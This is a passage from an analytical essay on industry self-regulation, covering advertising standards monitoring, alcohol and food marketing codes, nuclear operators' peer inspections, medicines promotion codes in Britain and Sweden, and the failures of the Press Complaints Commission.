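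Monitoring does not necessarily do fifteen times as much good as handling complaints. Software is best at finding many copies of the same obvious breach, such as a clinic promoting a prescription-only injection, while a single complaint can lead to a ruling that settles a new question for an entire sector. Monitoring led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, or 23 per cent of those published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* (2026). The number of advertisements changed or withdrawn also depends on what the ASA sets the software to look for. In 2025 that number fell by a third, to 22,383, even though the system scanned twice as many advertisements as the year before.

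Monitoring also lets the ASA check advertisements that nobody has complained about. In early 2025 it collected every online alcohol advertisement the system could capture, nearly 6,000 in all. ASA and CAP report that 96 per cent appeared to follow the alcohol rules.

### Inspections and threats

Every advertiser in a country faces much the same law, so we can't tell from British or American advertising whether the law in reserve causes the compliance. Better evidence comes from air pollution. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), the legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. A plant that used the offer was in effect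 promising to police itself. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants later improved their compliance.

Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

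The finding about threats is hard to reconcile with the common view that self-regulation works when government threatens to penalize the industry. One explanation is that a company that volunteers has decided the work is worth doing, while a company that signs up to escape a penalty has achieved its aim once it signs. Another is a selection effect, in which a threat may bring in reluctant companies that would otherwise have promised nothing. The average promise would then be worth less, even though the threat made no company behave worse and may have improved a few.

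Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, and heavy inspection is itself a form of pressure. Their study separated a regulator's continuing ability to catch violations from a warning meant to extract a promise. RSPB's comparison found that voluntary schemes did better when backed by regulation or a credible threat of it, but it grouped the two kinds of backing together. If Short and Toffel are right, the regulation may have contributed more than the threat.

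The plants also differ from most self-regulating industries in that binding law already covered them and government inspectors could enter them. An industry that faces only a possible future law has no such inspections. The threat of a law may be enough to get that industry to write a code, but the study gives little reason to expect companies to follow it once politicians lose interest. The American industry's plan for telephone information lines fits this pattern.

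Unlike the plants, most advertisers never promise to follow the code. The media that carry their advertisements hold them to it whether or not they agree. This avoids the problem of companies joining insincerely, and makes detection the more important part of Short and Toffel's result here. The ASA's software is a private substitute for inspectors, and its effect on companies' behaviour should depend on how likely they think it is to catch them.

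### Whether a rare referral deters anyone

Eight referrals in a year is very few, and a sceptic could reasonably say that advertisers don't worry about them. The ASA has long presented their rarity as a sign that the system works. An older *Compliance update*, written when Camden still took the referrals, called the legal backstop "a vital weapon in our armoury" that the ASA does not need to use often. The number fits both readings, because there may be few cases whether advertisers comply to avoid referral or ignore the authority behind the threat.

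Losing advertising space can cost a company far more than the risk of prosecution. Suppose the lamp seller makes £1,000 a week from the false claim and would continue for a year after the ruling, earning £52,000. If he has a 5 per cent chance of prosecution and would face a £10,000 fine, his expected fine is £500. With that chance of prosecution, the fine would have to exceed £1 million to make him stop on its own. But if platforms remove his advertisements and he loses 60 per cent of his sales, defiance costs him £31,200.

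But the CMA could fine a retailer with a worldwide turnover of £200 million up to £20 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of the maximum fine is an expected cost of £200,000, before legal fees and bad publicity, and few misleading discounts would earn that much. The retailer also has lawyers who know the law has changed, while the lamp seller may never have heard of the CMA.

The threat of a seldom-used referral probably deters established companies much more than small traders with little to lose. The cases the ASA refers support this, since they include sellers of fake driving licences, who are already breaking the law. Short and Toffel's finding about plants with poor records also supports it. A low success rate against such people would not prove that referral fails with everyone else.

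The threat still depends on Trading Standards being able to act, which outsiders have trouble checking. The consumer group Which? found so little public data on the service that in July 2024 it sent freedom of information requests to all 187 local teams in England, Scotland and Wales. It concluded that problems in the system were making the teams less effective, which harmed consumers and law-abiding businesses.

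## Rules that suit the industry and rules that cost it sales

The threat of legal enforcement can make a firm obey a rule, but the industry usually writes the rule, and some rules cost it much more than others. The difference is easy to see in advertising because the same bodies often police both false claims and ads that tempt children to drink or eat badly.

A ban on false claims mainly protects advertisers from one another. Limits on advertising alcohol to teenagers protect people outside the industry, and if the limits work, the whole industry sells less.

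Suppose ten alcohol companies compete, and each could run a campaign that raises its profit by 2 million. If the campaign relies on a false claim, perhaps 1.8 million of that comes from the nine rivals, 0.2 million from each. When all ten companies run such campaigns, each gains 2 million and loses 1.8 million, so a ban would cost each company only 0.2 million. If the campaign instead attracts young people who would not otherwise drink, each rival might lose only 0.05 million. When all ten companies run this kind of campaign, each ends up 1.55 million better off, so a ban would cost each company 1.55 million, or 15.5 million across the industry.

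Companies also have different reasons to enforce the two bans. A company that loses sales to a rival's false claim wants the rule read strictly. A brewer has less reason to want the rule on teenagers read strictly, because it would have to follow that reading too. Brewers may still accept some rule to head off a law, but they will prefer the mildest one that is enough to prevent it.

The difference between these two kinds of rules is a matter of degree. A ban on health claims for beer, for example, stops brewers from cheating each other but also costs them all some sales.

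### Alcohol codes

*Industry Self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 96 publications. Nineteen compared advertisements with a particular code, and all of them found breaches. Fifteen concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded it was effective.

The breach rates are less reliable. Five studies started with advertisements already suspected of breaking the code and, unsurprisingly, found that all of them did. Studies that took a random sample, or every advertisement in a period, found rates of 12 to 86 per cent on television and 0 to 52 per cent in magazines. Three studies of American magazines found rates of about 4 per cent or less. Only a quarter of the studies of advertising content used a validated rating method, and one study's breach rate varied from 60 to 100 per cent depending on how it calculated a violation.

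British figures differ even more. Noel and Babor cite a compliance rate of 99.7 per cent for alcohol advertisements in 2009, but a 2011 study of digital alcohol marketing found that 74 per cent broke the British code. Vague wording may be part of the reason. Many alcohol codes forbid content that appeals "primarily" to people under age, so a brewer can defend a cartoon that is popular with teenagers by saying that adults like it too.

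The rules on audiences are more precise, but lenient. A typical code forbids alcohol advertising where more than 30 per cent of the audience is under age, and the American limit is now 28.4 per cent, according to *Harmful Marketing*. Only about 15 per cent of people aged 12 and over in the United States are below the drinking age, so a programme can attract nearly twice the normal proportion of minors and still carry beer advertisements. According to the Federal Trade Commission, 99.5 per cent of online alcohol advertisements met the 30 per cent limit in the first half of 2011. But the limit applies to the make-up of each audience, not to the number of advertisements, and Noel and colleagues found that young people's exposure had grown over the years even as compliance improved.

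Companies can follow a rule that costs them sales if it is clear and somebody counts the breaches. Ireland's alcohol monitoring body recorded 28 breaches of the limits on television exposure in 2006 and one in 2011, although the limits had become stricter in between.

Some evidence also suggests that companies get more out of these systems than the public does. The Marin Institute, a campaign group, examined 78 complaints to the American spirits industry's association between 2004 and 2007. Complaints from companies in the industry were 12.7 times as likely to succeed as those from anyone else. Companies may have sent in better cases, since they know the code and can afford lawyers. But one would also expect this pattern from a system that mainly settles disputes between competitors.

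None of this shows how much self-regulation affects drinking. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* identified two earlier reviews of the question. One found no evidence either way, and the other drew a negative conclusion from a single study that did not support it.

### Food pledges and the British law

Food companies in many countries have pledged not to advertise unhealthy products to children. *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) found that industry-sponsored reports described very high adherence to these pledges, while peer-reviewed studies continued to show a great deal of unhealthy food advertising aimed at children.

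A company can keep a promise to limit advertising to children and still reach more of them. Suppose a cereal maker promises not to advertise its sugary brands during programmes with a mostly young audience. It drops a cartoon with 200,000 viewers, of whom 160,000 are children, and buys time in a talent show with 8 million viewers, of whom 1.6 million are children. An auditor would find full compliance, even though the advertisement would reach ten times as many children.

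A government can make the same mistake. In 2007 Britain restricted advertising for unhealthy food around television programmes that particularly appeal to children. *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children* (Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2012) compared all the advertisements shown in one region during a week before the change and a week after it. Broadcasters followed the rules almost without exception, but unhealthy food made up as large a share of the advertising children saw as before.

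Compulsory rules nevertheless seem to do better on average. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022), prepared for the World Health Organization, covers 44 studies of food marketing policies, all observational and most of moderate quality. A later review, *Would Reducing Children's Exposure to Food Advertising Prevent Unhealthy Weight Gain?*, reports that evaluations consistently favour government rules over voluntary ones. Some policies were associated with less exposure and fewer purchases of unhealthy food, but none of the studies in the fullest recent synthesis measured body weight. Countries that legislate may also differ from those that don't, for instance in how worried parents already are.

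Britain took more than five years to replace its own approach. Boris Johnson's government proposed a much wider ban in 2020, according to The Grocer, and Parliament provided for it in the Health and Care Act 2022. Ministers delayed the start from January 2023 to October 2025, and then to 5 January 2026 while they clarified an exemption for brand advertising. The law bars companies from advertising identifiable "less healthy" products on television between 5:30am and 9pm, or in paid online space at any hour (Pinsent Masons, 2026).

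Advertisers agreed to follow the restrictions from October 2025 anyway. A House of Lords committee considered that promise unenforceable, according to Taylor Wessing's *HFSS promotion, placement and advertising* (2026). But the Advertising Association's *AA Comment on Less Healthy Food Advertising Restrictions Take Legal Effect* (2026) describes strong compliance in the weeks before Christmas, a valuable season for food companies. If the trade body is right, companies kept a voluntary rule that cost them sales. However, they had little to gain by refusing, because the law would bind them and their competitors three months later.

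The law still lets companies advertise a brand if viewers can't identify a less healthy product in the ad, and it exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK advertising rules on less healthy foods enter into force* (2026). Campaigners quoted in BMJ Group's *Junk food advertising ban “loopholes” need to be closed, campaigners say* argue that brand advertising considerably weakens the ban, which also doesn't cover billboards.

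Osborne Clarke's *UK LHF advertising restrictions in force* (2026) describes how the Committees of Advertising Practice wrote the statutory limits into their codes. The ASA decides individual cases, so the arrangement is a form of co-regulation.

The government forecasts that the ban will remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity, according to ADPH's *Ban on adverts for less healthy food and drinks comes into force* (2026). Spread evenly over roughly 13 million children, that is about 550 calories per child a year, or 1.5 a day. A change that small would be hard to detect in surveys of children's weight. Studies of what children see and what families buy should test the law sooner.

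### The nuclear operators' inspectors

American nuclear operators have accepted far more intrusive rules than any brewer. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO has since become a favourite model for other industries. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, studied it as a possible model for oil companies. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power for AI companies.

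In 2010 INPO covered 66 sites with 104 reactors. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two on their report. They also watched the staff deal with simulated emergencies.

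INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. A chief executive quoted in *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book on INPO's early years, called the way INPO used these grades "management by embarrassment". At an annual conference, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

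The public does not see the grades. At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers, but Rees noticed that the reports were very tactful. Chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal, and INPO's staff were holding back. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later chief executive of INPO, said this made discussions more candid.

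Insurance adds financial pressure to the embarrassment. Operators insure their plants against damage through a mutual company they own together. The insurer can see INPO's ratings and charges the best-rated plants less. An operator that left INPO would probably lose this insurance.

Nuclear operators put up with INPO's oversight partly because they barely competed with one another. For much of INPO's history, public regulators set many operators' electricity prices to cover reasonable costs, so customers paid for safety and an operator had little to gain by cutting corners. Nor do households use less electricity because a reactor is well run. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) points out that an accident could close every plant, since the country has other ways to make electricity. Operators also share the bill for one another's accidents under the federal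 Price-Anderson Act. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls that law a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation.

But INPO worked alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had about 4,000 employees to INPO's 400. The NRC inspects plants itself and has the legal power to close them, which INPO lacks.

The case that made INPO's reputation also involved the NRC. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors, wrote stern letters and met the company's executives, with little result. More than two years later the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their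 jobs. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant, though INPO's admirers treat the case as proof of INPO's power.

### What else could explain the safety record

American nuclear plants have improved greatly. In the early 1970s they generated less than half the electricity they could have generated running constantly at full power, and by 2010 they generated 91 per cent. The risk of an unplanned shutdown was already falling before Three Mile Island and fell faster afterwards, especially at the plants that had been worst. An INPO index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

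Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major cause, but they list several others. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident. The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, so more reactors came under experienced operators. State regulators, and later wholesale electricity markets, began to reward owners for keeping their plants running. Operators also redesigned control rooms that had made emergencies harder to handle. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists this change separately from the management reforms.

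Mergers and wholesale markets came mostly in the 1990s or later, so they can't explain a faster fall in shutdowns soon after 1979. INPO and the NRC remain as possible causes, but their effects are hard to separate because both changed what they did at about the same time. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. The worst plants might also have improved the most without any new programme, because unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

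High output is an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant that keeps running when it should stop for repairs also produces more electricity. Taylor and Wolak worry about owners delaying repairs in this way, since an owner that sells into a wholesale market can earn enormous profits by staying open during a price spike.

The absence of another major American reactor accident is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 100 reactors have operated for 47 years, a total of 4,700 reactor-years. If the risk were one major accident per 4,700 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be 37 per cent.

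A better test may be under way. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), changes the agency adopted in March 2026, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC justified the cut partly by the plants' improved performance. If that performance depends mainly on INPO and the operators' fear of a shared disaster, it should hold up with fewer government inspections. If it slips, the inspections probably mattered more than they appeared to. But the NRC can still close a plant, so the test will not show how well INPO would work without a regulator.

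### Interests or institutional design

The contrast between nuclear power and alcohol suggests that self-regulation depends more on whether good conduct is in the industry's interest than on how the scheme is designed. INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, has changed its members' conduct far more than Britain's alcohol rules have, although the design of the British system looks more trustworthy. The British system has a public complaints process and an adjudicating panel made up mostly of outsiders, while INPO has a board of industry executives and keeps its grades secret.

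Shared interests were not enough by themselves, though. Nuclear operators already faced a common danger before 1979, but by Rees's account each behaved like an "island unto itself". The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989 hurt oil companies as a group, and they promised to pay for research on cleaning up spills, but they soon lost interest. Chemical companies had a common reputation to protect after Bhopal, yet the early members of Responsible Care cut toxic emissions more slowly than non-members.

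American electricity companies provide a closer comparison, because they also had a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. The companies had opposed regulation, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back in favour of the plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO, so it took part in both a demanding scheme and a feeble one. Its interests in the two schemes differed, because a coal ash spill at one company was unlikely to close every coal plant in the country. But the coal ash plan also had nothing like INPO's inspections, so we can't tell from this comparison whether interests or design explain the different results.

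An industry's interests probably determine most of how strict a rule it writes, while whether firms obey the rule depends mostly on how the scheme is designed. Alcohol companies obeyed the limit on young audiences almost perfectly, but they had set it at about twice the proportion of minors in the population. Early Responsible Care had the opposite problem, because its code called for real improvements but there was no way to secure them. If so, better judges and heavier penalties will do little for a rule that costs an industry sales as long as the industry chooses the limit. Under Britain's food law, the industry no longer makes that choice, but the ASA still handles the cases.

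## Who judges: the independence of the adjudicator

A code does little to restrain a company if the people who judge complaints are unwilling to rule against it, or if the worst cases never reach them. Most industry bodies describe their judges as independent. The claim is easier to check in parts:

- Appointment: who chooses the judges, and who can remove them?
- Money: who sets the budget, and can a company withhold its share?
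- Rules: who writes and amends the code?
- Complaints: who may start a case?
- Investigation: can the body look into a problem that nobody has complained about?
- Appeals: who hears them, and who appoints those people?

A body can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, outsiders hold most of the seats on the council of Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, but the industry writes the code.

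### Medicines codes in Britain and Sweden

The law in Britain and Sweden restricts how companies promote medicines, but the public regulators leave much of the supervision to the industry. The British trade association has had a code since 1958. In 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to apply the code at arm's length, though the PMCPA is still legally a division of the association.

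Suppose a hospital doctor complains that a leaflet exaggerates how well a diabetes drug works. A case manager at the PMCPA decides whether the complaint goes ahead. If the manager rejects it, the doctor can ask an outside referee to reconsider. If the complaint goes ahead, the company gives its side, and at least two members of a staff panel rule on it. The case manager cannot be one of them, and anyone who used to work for the company must stay out of its cases for at least three years.

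Either side can then appeal. According to PMCPA's *Code of Practice Appeal Board*, the appeal board has nine independent members, including a legally qualified chair, doctors, pharmacists and a nurse, and eight from drug companies. The independent members must be in the majority for every case. But the trade association's board appoints all seventeen, consulting the medicines regulator about the independent ones.

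PMCPA's *Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority* states that the chief executive reports to the trade association's president on administration but not on decisions in cases. The president must also consult the appeal board's chair before assessing how the chief executive has run the complaints system. These rules make it harder for the industry to interfere in a particular case.

The industry keeps control of the procedure. In August 2026 the PMCPA (2026) proposed changes to it, which need approval from the trade association's board and general meeting. One change would reduce the role of outsiders. If a complainant and a case manager disagree about which clauses of the code a complaint raises, the PMCPA's chief executive would make the final decision, and the complainant could no longer take the dispute to a referee or insist on keeping a disputed clause.

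PMCPA's annual report for 2025 credits the panel with a good record because the parties accepted, or the appeal board upheld, 98 per cent of its rulings. The figure suggests that the panel is consistent, but it is weak evidence of independence, since a panel and an appeal board that both favoured the industry could reach the same rate.

Sweden's system also has two tiers. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) describes how a physician called the information examiner decides most cases, while a committee hears appeals, as well as complaints from the medicines regulator. In 2013, people from the industry held six of the committee's twelve seats. The trade association appointed all the members, after consulting consumer and medical bodies about those from outside the industry.

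The Swedish system looked slightly less independent than the British one in its appointments. But Swedish companies had to send the examiner copies of their printed promotions, mailings, films and internet advertisements, and the examiner searched them for breaches. British companies had to send material only on request.

### Who brings the cases

Zetterqvist and colleagues counted the complaints that each country's bodies registered from 2004 to 2012. The totals were almost the same, but the complaints came from very different sources.

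| Source of complaint | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 243 | 255 |
| Health professionals | 370 | 68 |
| Other individuals | 192 | 34 |
| Medicines regulator | 7 | 99 |
| The body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Other | 119 | 30 |
| Total | 933 | 916 |

Both codes required the bodies to monitor promotions, yet monitoring by the British authority, the PMCPA, led to only two cases in nine years. A power to investigate is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the body uses it. The PMCPA now says it wants to be more proactive, and its 2026 proposals would let it examine a wider range of material.

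Rival companies supplied about a quarter of the complaints in each country. As in American advertising, rivals have the knowledge and the motive to object. However, a company must normally try to settle privately with its rival first, and it pays the charge if its complaint fails. A private settlement may stop a leaflet, but doctors who have already read it may never learn that it was wrong. Rivals also have little reason to complain about a practice that they all use.

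Company insiders can report things that rivals don't see, such as what sales representatives are told to say to doctors. In Britain, 45 complaints came from current or former industry employees, about half of them anonymous. Sweden, which did not normally keep complainants' names secret, had none. Many of the serious British cases involved sales representatives or hospitality for doctors, while Zetterqvist and colleagues found no serious Swedish ruling under the rules on gifts and hospitality. Swedish companies may have behaved better in this respect, but a system that relies heavily on reading advertisements would not detect lavish hospitality.

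Anonymity makes a complaint harder to prove. A person complaining to the PMCPA has to show that a breach is more likely than not, and the panel can't question someone it can't contact. In 2025, the PMCPA received 65 complaints from anonymous complainants it couldn't contact, and 19 of them (29 per cent) reached the panel, compared with about 42 per cent of other complaints.

The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, has a code on companies' dealings with health professionals but no body that hears complaints and publishes rulings, so most questions about an adjudicator's independence don't arise. The Food and Drug Administration regulates promotion directly, and many of the biggest marketing cases began with whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who exposes fraud against a government health programme can receive a share of the money recovered. *Pharmaceutical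 Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* compares such cases with 74 British rulings on companies that promoted drugs for unapproved uses. Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest that Europe may have had few such high-profile cases partly because it doesn't reward whistleblowers financially.

### The Press Complaints Commission

British newspaper and magazine publishers set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991, after the lawyer David Calcutt, in a government-commissioned review, gave them 18 months to show that voluntary self-regulation could work. In 1993 he concluded that it had failed and called for a statutory tribunal, but the government did not create one.

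Outsiders held a majority of the commission's seats, a larger share than on Sweden's medicines committee, but the industry controlled it in other ways. According to the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*, publishers funded the commission through a finance board, which could appoint the chair on any terms it liked. A separate committee of serving editors and executives wrote the code.

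The finance board said it had never refused the commission's requests for more money. The journalism professor Roy Greenslade argued that the board had no need to interfere, because the commission's leaders knew that they depended on the people they were judging. An internal review in 2010 found that the commission's funding had not risen in real terms for five years, although its work had grown significantly. Industry funding need not make an adjudicator this dependent. Advertisers pay for the Advertising Standards Authority too, but the commission's former chair, Baroness Buscombe, said that the publishers' finance board was much more involved in spending decisions than the Authority's funders were.

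Serving editors also sat on the commission. They left the room when it discussed their own newspapers, but they still had a conflict of interest because the commission followed its earlier decisions. If an editor helped to rule that a rival was not entitled to print photographs of an actor on a private beach, the ruling would count against the editor's own paper the next time it wanted to print similar pictures.

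Publishers could also threaten to leave. Buscombe said that both the *Daily Mirror* and the *Financial Times* had done so after adverse rulings.

### The phone-hacking reports

The commission could normally consider a complaint only from the person affected. This rule was poorly suited to phone hacking, in which journalists or their investigators listened to other people's voicemail, because the victims seldom knew it had happened. In 2003 the commission told Parliament that it had learned of only one breach of its eavesdropping rule in ten years, and presented this as evidence that the code worked.

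The commission also failed to investigate effectively when it had the chance. In 2007 a court jailed a *News of the World* reporter, Clive Goodman, and an investigator, Glenn Mulcaire, for hacking. The commission wrote to the paper's new editor, who had been in New York when the offences took place. It did not question the previous editor, Andy Coulson, saying that he had resigned and no longer answered to it. The commission reported that it had found no evidence that anyone else at the paper was involved. Its chair later wrote to the head of the finance board that the report had been well received, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall".

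In July 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World*'s owner had paid large sums to settle hacking claims quietly. When the commission looked again, it knew of an email containing a transcript of hacked messages, apparently meant for another reporter. It also knew that the judge in the criminal case had referred to Mulcaire's dealings with other people at the paper, and that a lawyer had said there might be 6,000 victims. It wrote to the editor twice but did not ask for any documents. In November it reported that nothing suggested it had been misled in 2007, and that the *Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing". It withdrew the report in July 2011, as the scale of the hacking became public.

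By then a major publisher had left. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, owner of the *Express* and *Star* newspapers, refused to pay its contribution, and the commission could no longer handle complaints about those papers. Northern & Shell's executives called the commission a club and said they doubted its independence. Their explanation may have been partly self-serving, but it shows how a reputation for favouring insiders can give a company an excuse to leave.

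The medicines regulator directly supervises any drug company that leaves the PMCPA's system. Northern & Shell still had to obey the general law, but no other body applied a press code to it. Even in medicines, leaving can delay action, so the PMCPA has proposed that companies remain liable for complaints it received before they gave notice.

### How much independence explains

The government set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Justice Leveson. The inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and Its Effectiveness* (2012) identified "a profound lack of any functional or meaningful independence" as central to the failure. But Leveson also blamed weak powers, weak sanctions, too little money and incomplete membership, so the case doesn't show how much the lack of independence mattered on its own.

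The commission appears to have been reluctant as well as weak. It could not compel a newspaper to hand over documents, but it could have asked for them and published a refusal, but did not. It also never used its power to hold oral hearings. Its chair's satisfaction at having ended the political argument also suggests reluctance.

But the police, who were independent of the newspapers and had far greater powers, also said in 2009 that there had been only a handful of victims. The commission relied on their statements. A more independent commission might have reached the same conclusion, though it would have had less reason to belittle the newspaper that disagreed.

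### Whether experts from the industry should decide

Industry members bring knowledge that outsiders may lack. A medical director at a drug company can spot a misleading graph quickly, and an editor knows how a newsroom gets its stories. Industry members can also be strict. Lord Grade, a lay member of the press commission, told the inquiry that editors were the first to condemn clear breaches and sometimes strengthened the criticism in a ruling. American nuclear operators were also tough when they inspected one another's plants, but they shared an interest in strictness that newspapers competing for intrusive stories lacked.

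Leveson accepted that serving editors had valuable expertise, but he thought they should advise only on the code and play no part in deciding complaints, even as advisers. Similarly, when Ofcom wrote its broadcasting code, its staff discussed the rules at length with working journalists and producers, but its board made the decisions, and nobody active in the industry sat on it. Former journalists and retired executives could serve as judges. Some objected that they would be out of touch, but Leveson replied that broadcasting had also changed very quickly and Ofcom had still used such people successfully.

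Judges from outside an industry may still misunderstand technical evidence. The medicines appeal board partly addresses this by including independent doctors, pharmacists and a nurse, who can assess claims about drugs but don't work for drug companies.

### The two successors

The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* proposed a new self-regulatory body whose board would include no serving editors. A largely independent panel would appoint the board. Funding agreements would last four or five years. The body could accept complaints from third parties and start its own investigations, and its members would have to cooperate. Editors could help draft the code, but the board would adopt it. 5RB's *Recommends an independent regulator underpinned by statute* reported that Leveson also wanted Ofcom to verify that the body was independent and effective.

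Most national newspapers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which replaced the commission in September 2014. The *Express* and *Star* titles returned to self-regulation by joining it. Serving editors do not judge complaints at IPSO, and it can open its own investigations. But publishers still control the company that funds it, and editors still make up most of the committee that writes its code.

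The other successor, Impress, follows Leveson's design more closely. In 2016 it won approval from a recognition panel, which politicians had set up under a royal charter to do the job Leveson had proposed for Ofcom. Much of its early funding came from a charity backed by the family of Max Mosley, a campaigner for tighter press regulation, so critics questioned its independence as well. Its members are mostly small publishers. Leveson had hoped larger ones would join an approved body because a newspaper that refused might have to pay its opponent's legal costs even after winning in court. Parliament passed a version of this rule in 2013, but ministers never brought its main provision into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

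## Sanctions: what medicines marketing codes show about penalties

Even an independent judge makes little difference if the penalties for losing a case are negligible. When the PMCPA, Britain's medicines code authority, finds a drug company in breach, the company must stop the activity and promise in writing to avoid similar breaches. The PMCPA also publishes a report on the case and charges the company for each "matter", or separate allegation, that it lost.

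More serious breaches can bring heavier penalties. If a company breaches Clause 2 of the code, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, the PMCPA places a notice in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press. The appeal board can publicly reprimand a company, require it to issue a correction or recover its leaflets, or order an audit of its procedures. It can also report the company to the board of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which can suspend or expel the company.

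The table shows how often the main sanctions followed complaints made between 2022 and 2024, which led to 356 cases. The counts come from PMCPA's annual report for 2025. The prices come from PMCPA's *Administrative charges* and have applied since 2024. A case can appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Price for a member company | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the code | £5,000 per matter, or £13,000 after a failed appeal | 233 |
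| Breach of Clause 2 | £4,000 towards press notices | 46 |
| Public reprimand | £4,000 towards press notices | 2 |
| Audit | Up to £40,000 | 2 |
| Corrective statement | £4,000 towards press notices | 0 |
| Report to the ABPI's board | Possible suspension or expulsion | 0 |

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that cares only about profit when:

chance of detection × cost of the penalty > gain from breaking the code

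Detection here means that somebody notices the breach, complains and can prove it. Suppose a misleading leaflet about a diabetes drug would earn its maker an extra £2 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the PMCPA will rule against it. If the company loses on three matters and breaches Clause 2, it pays £19,000, so the expected cost is 5 per cent of that, or £950. For the expected cost to match the gain, the penalty would have to be £40 million (£2 million divided by 0.05).

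Better detection would lower that figure. With a 50 per cent chance of a ruling, a £4 million penalty would be enough. But even if every breach led to a ruling, a £19,000 charge would not outweigh a £2 million gain.

The company also loses whatever the leaflet would have earned after the ruling. If half the profit is still to be made when the ruling comes, the cost rises to £1,019,000 and the expected cost to about £51,000. A faster ruling therefore costs the company more, but the PMCPA has been slow. It took an average of 52 weeks to complete cases from 2024. The average for 2025 cases so far is 34 weeks (Fell, 2026, *2025 Annual Report*). That average will rise, because 23 of the 100 cases were still open in June 2026.

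The calculation leaves out bad publicity, which the PMCPA has called its main sanction. If doctors who read a notice stopped trusting the company's sales representatives, the company could lose far more than £19,000. However, there were 46 breaches of Clause 2 in three years, more than one a month, so readers may stop paying attention to the notices. The calculation also leaves out managers who follow the code because they think it is right.

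### Repeat offenders in Britain and Sweden

If the sanctions deterred drug companies, the same companies should not keep committing serious breaches. Zetterqvist and colleagues examined this in their study of British and Swedish rulings from 2004 to 2012.

| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Serious cases | 100 | 101 |
| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
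| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

About 64 per cent of British complaints and 59 per cent of Swedish ones ended in a finding of breach. These rates reflect the quality of the complaints more than how much marketing broke the code. Repeated breaches by the same company are more informative. Across the two countries, 46 companies committed at least one serious breach, and seven committed more than ten each. Pfizer had the most, with 19.

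Large companies run more campaigns, so they would have more breaches even if they were as careful as smaller ones. A company has less excuse for breaking a promise it made after losing a case, and the British authority found 38 such breaches. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its erectile dysfunction drug Levitra worked rapidly, despite three successive rulings against it. Some of these failures may have been administrative, such as an old leaflet that nobody withdrew, but a company that feared the penalty would have checked for such mistakes.

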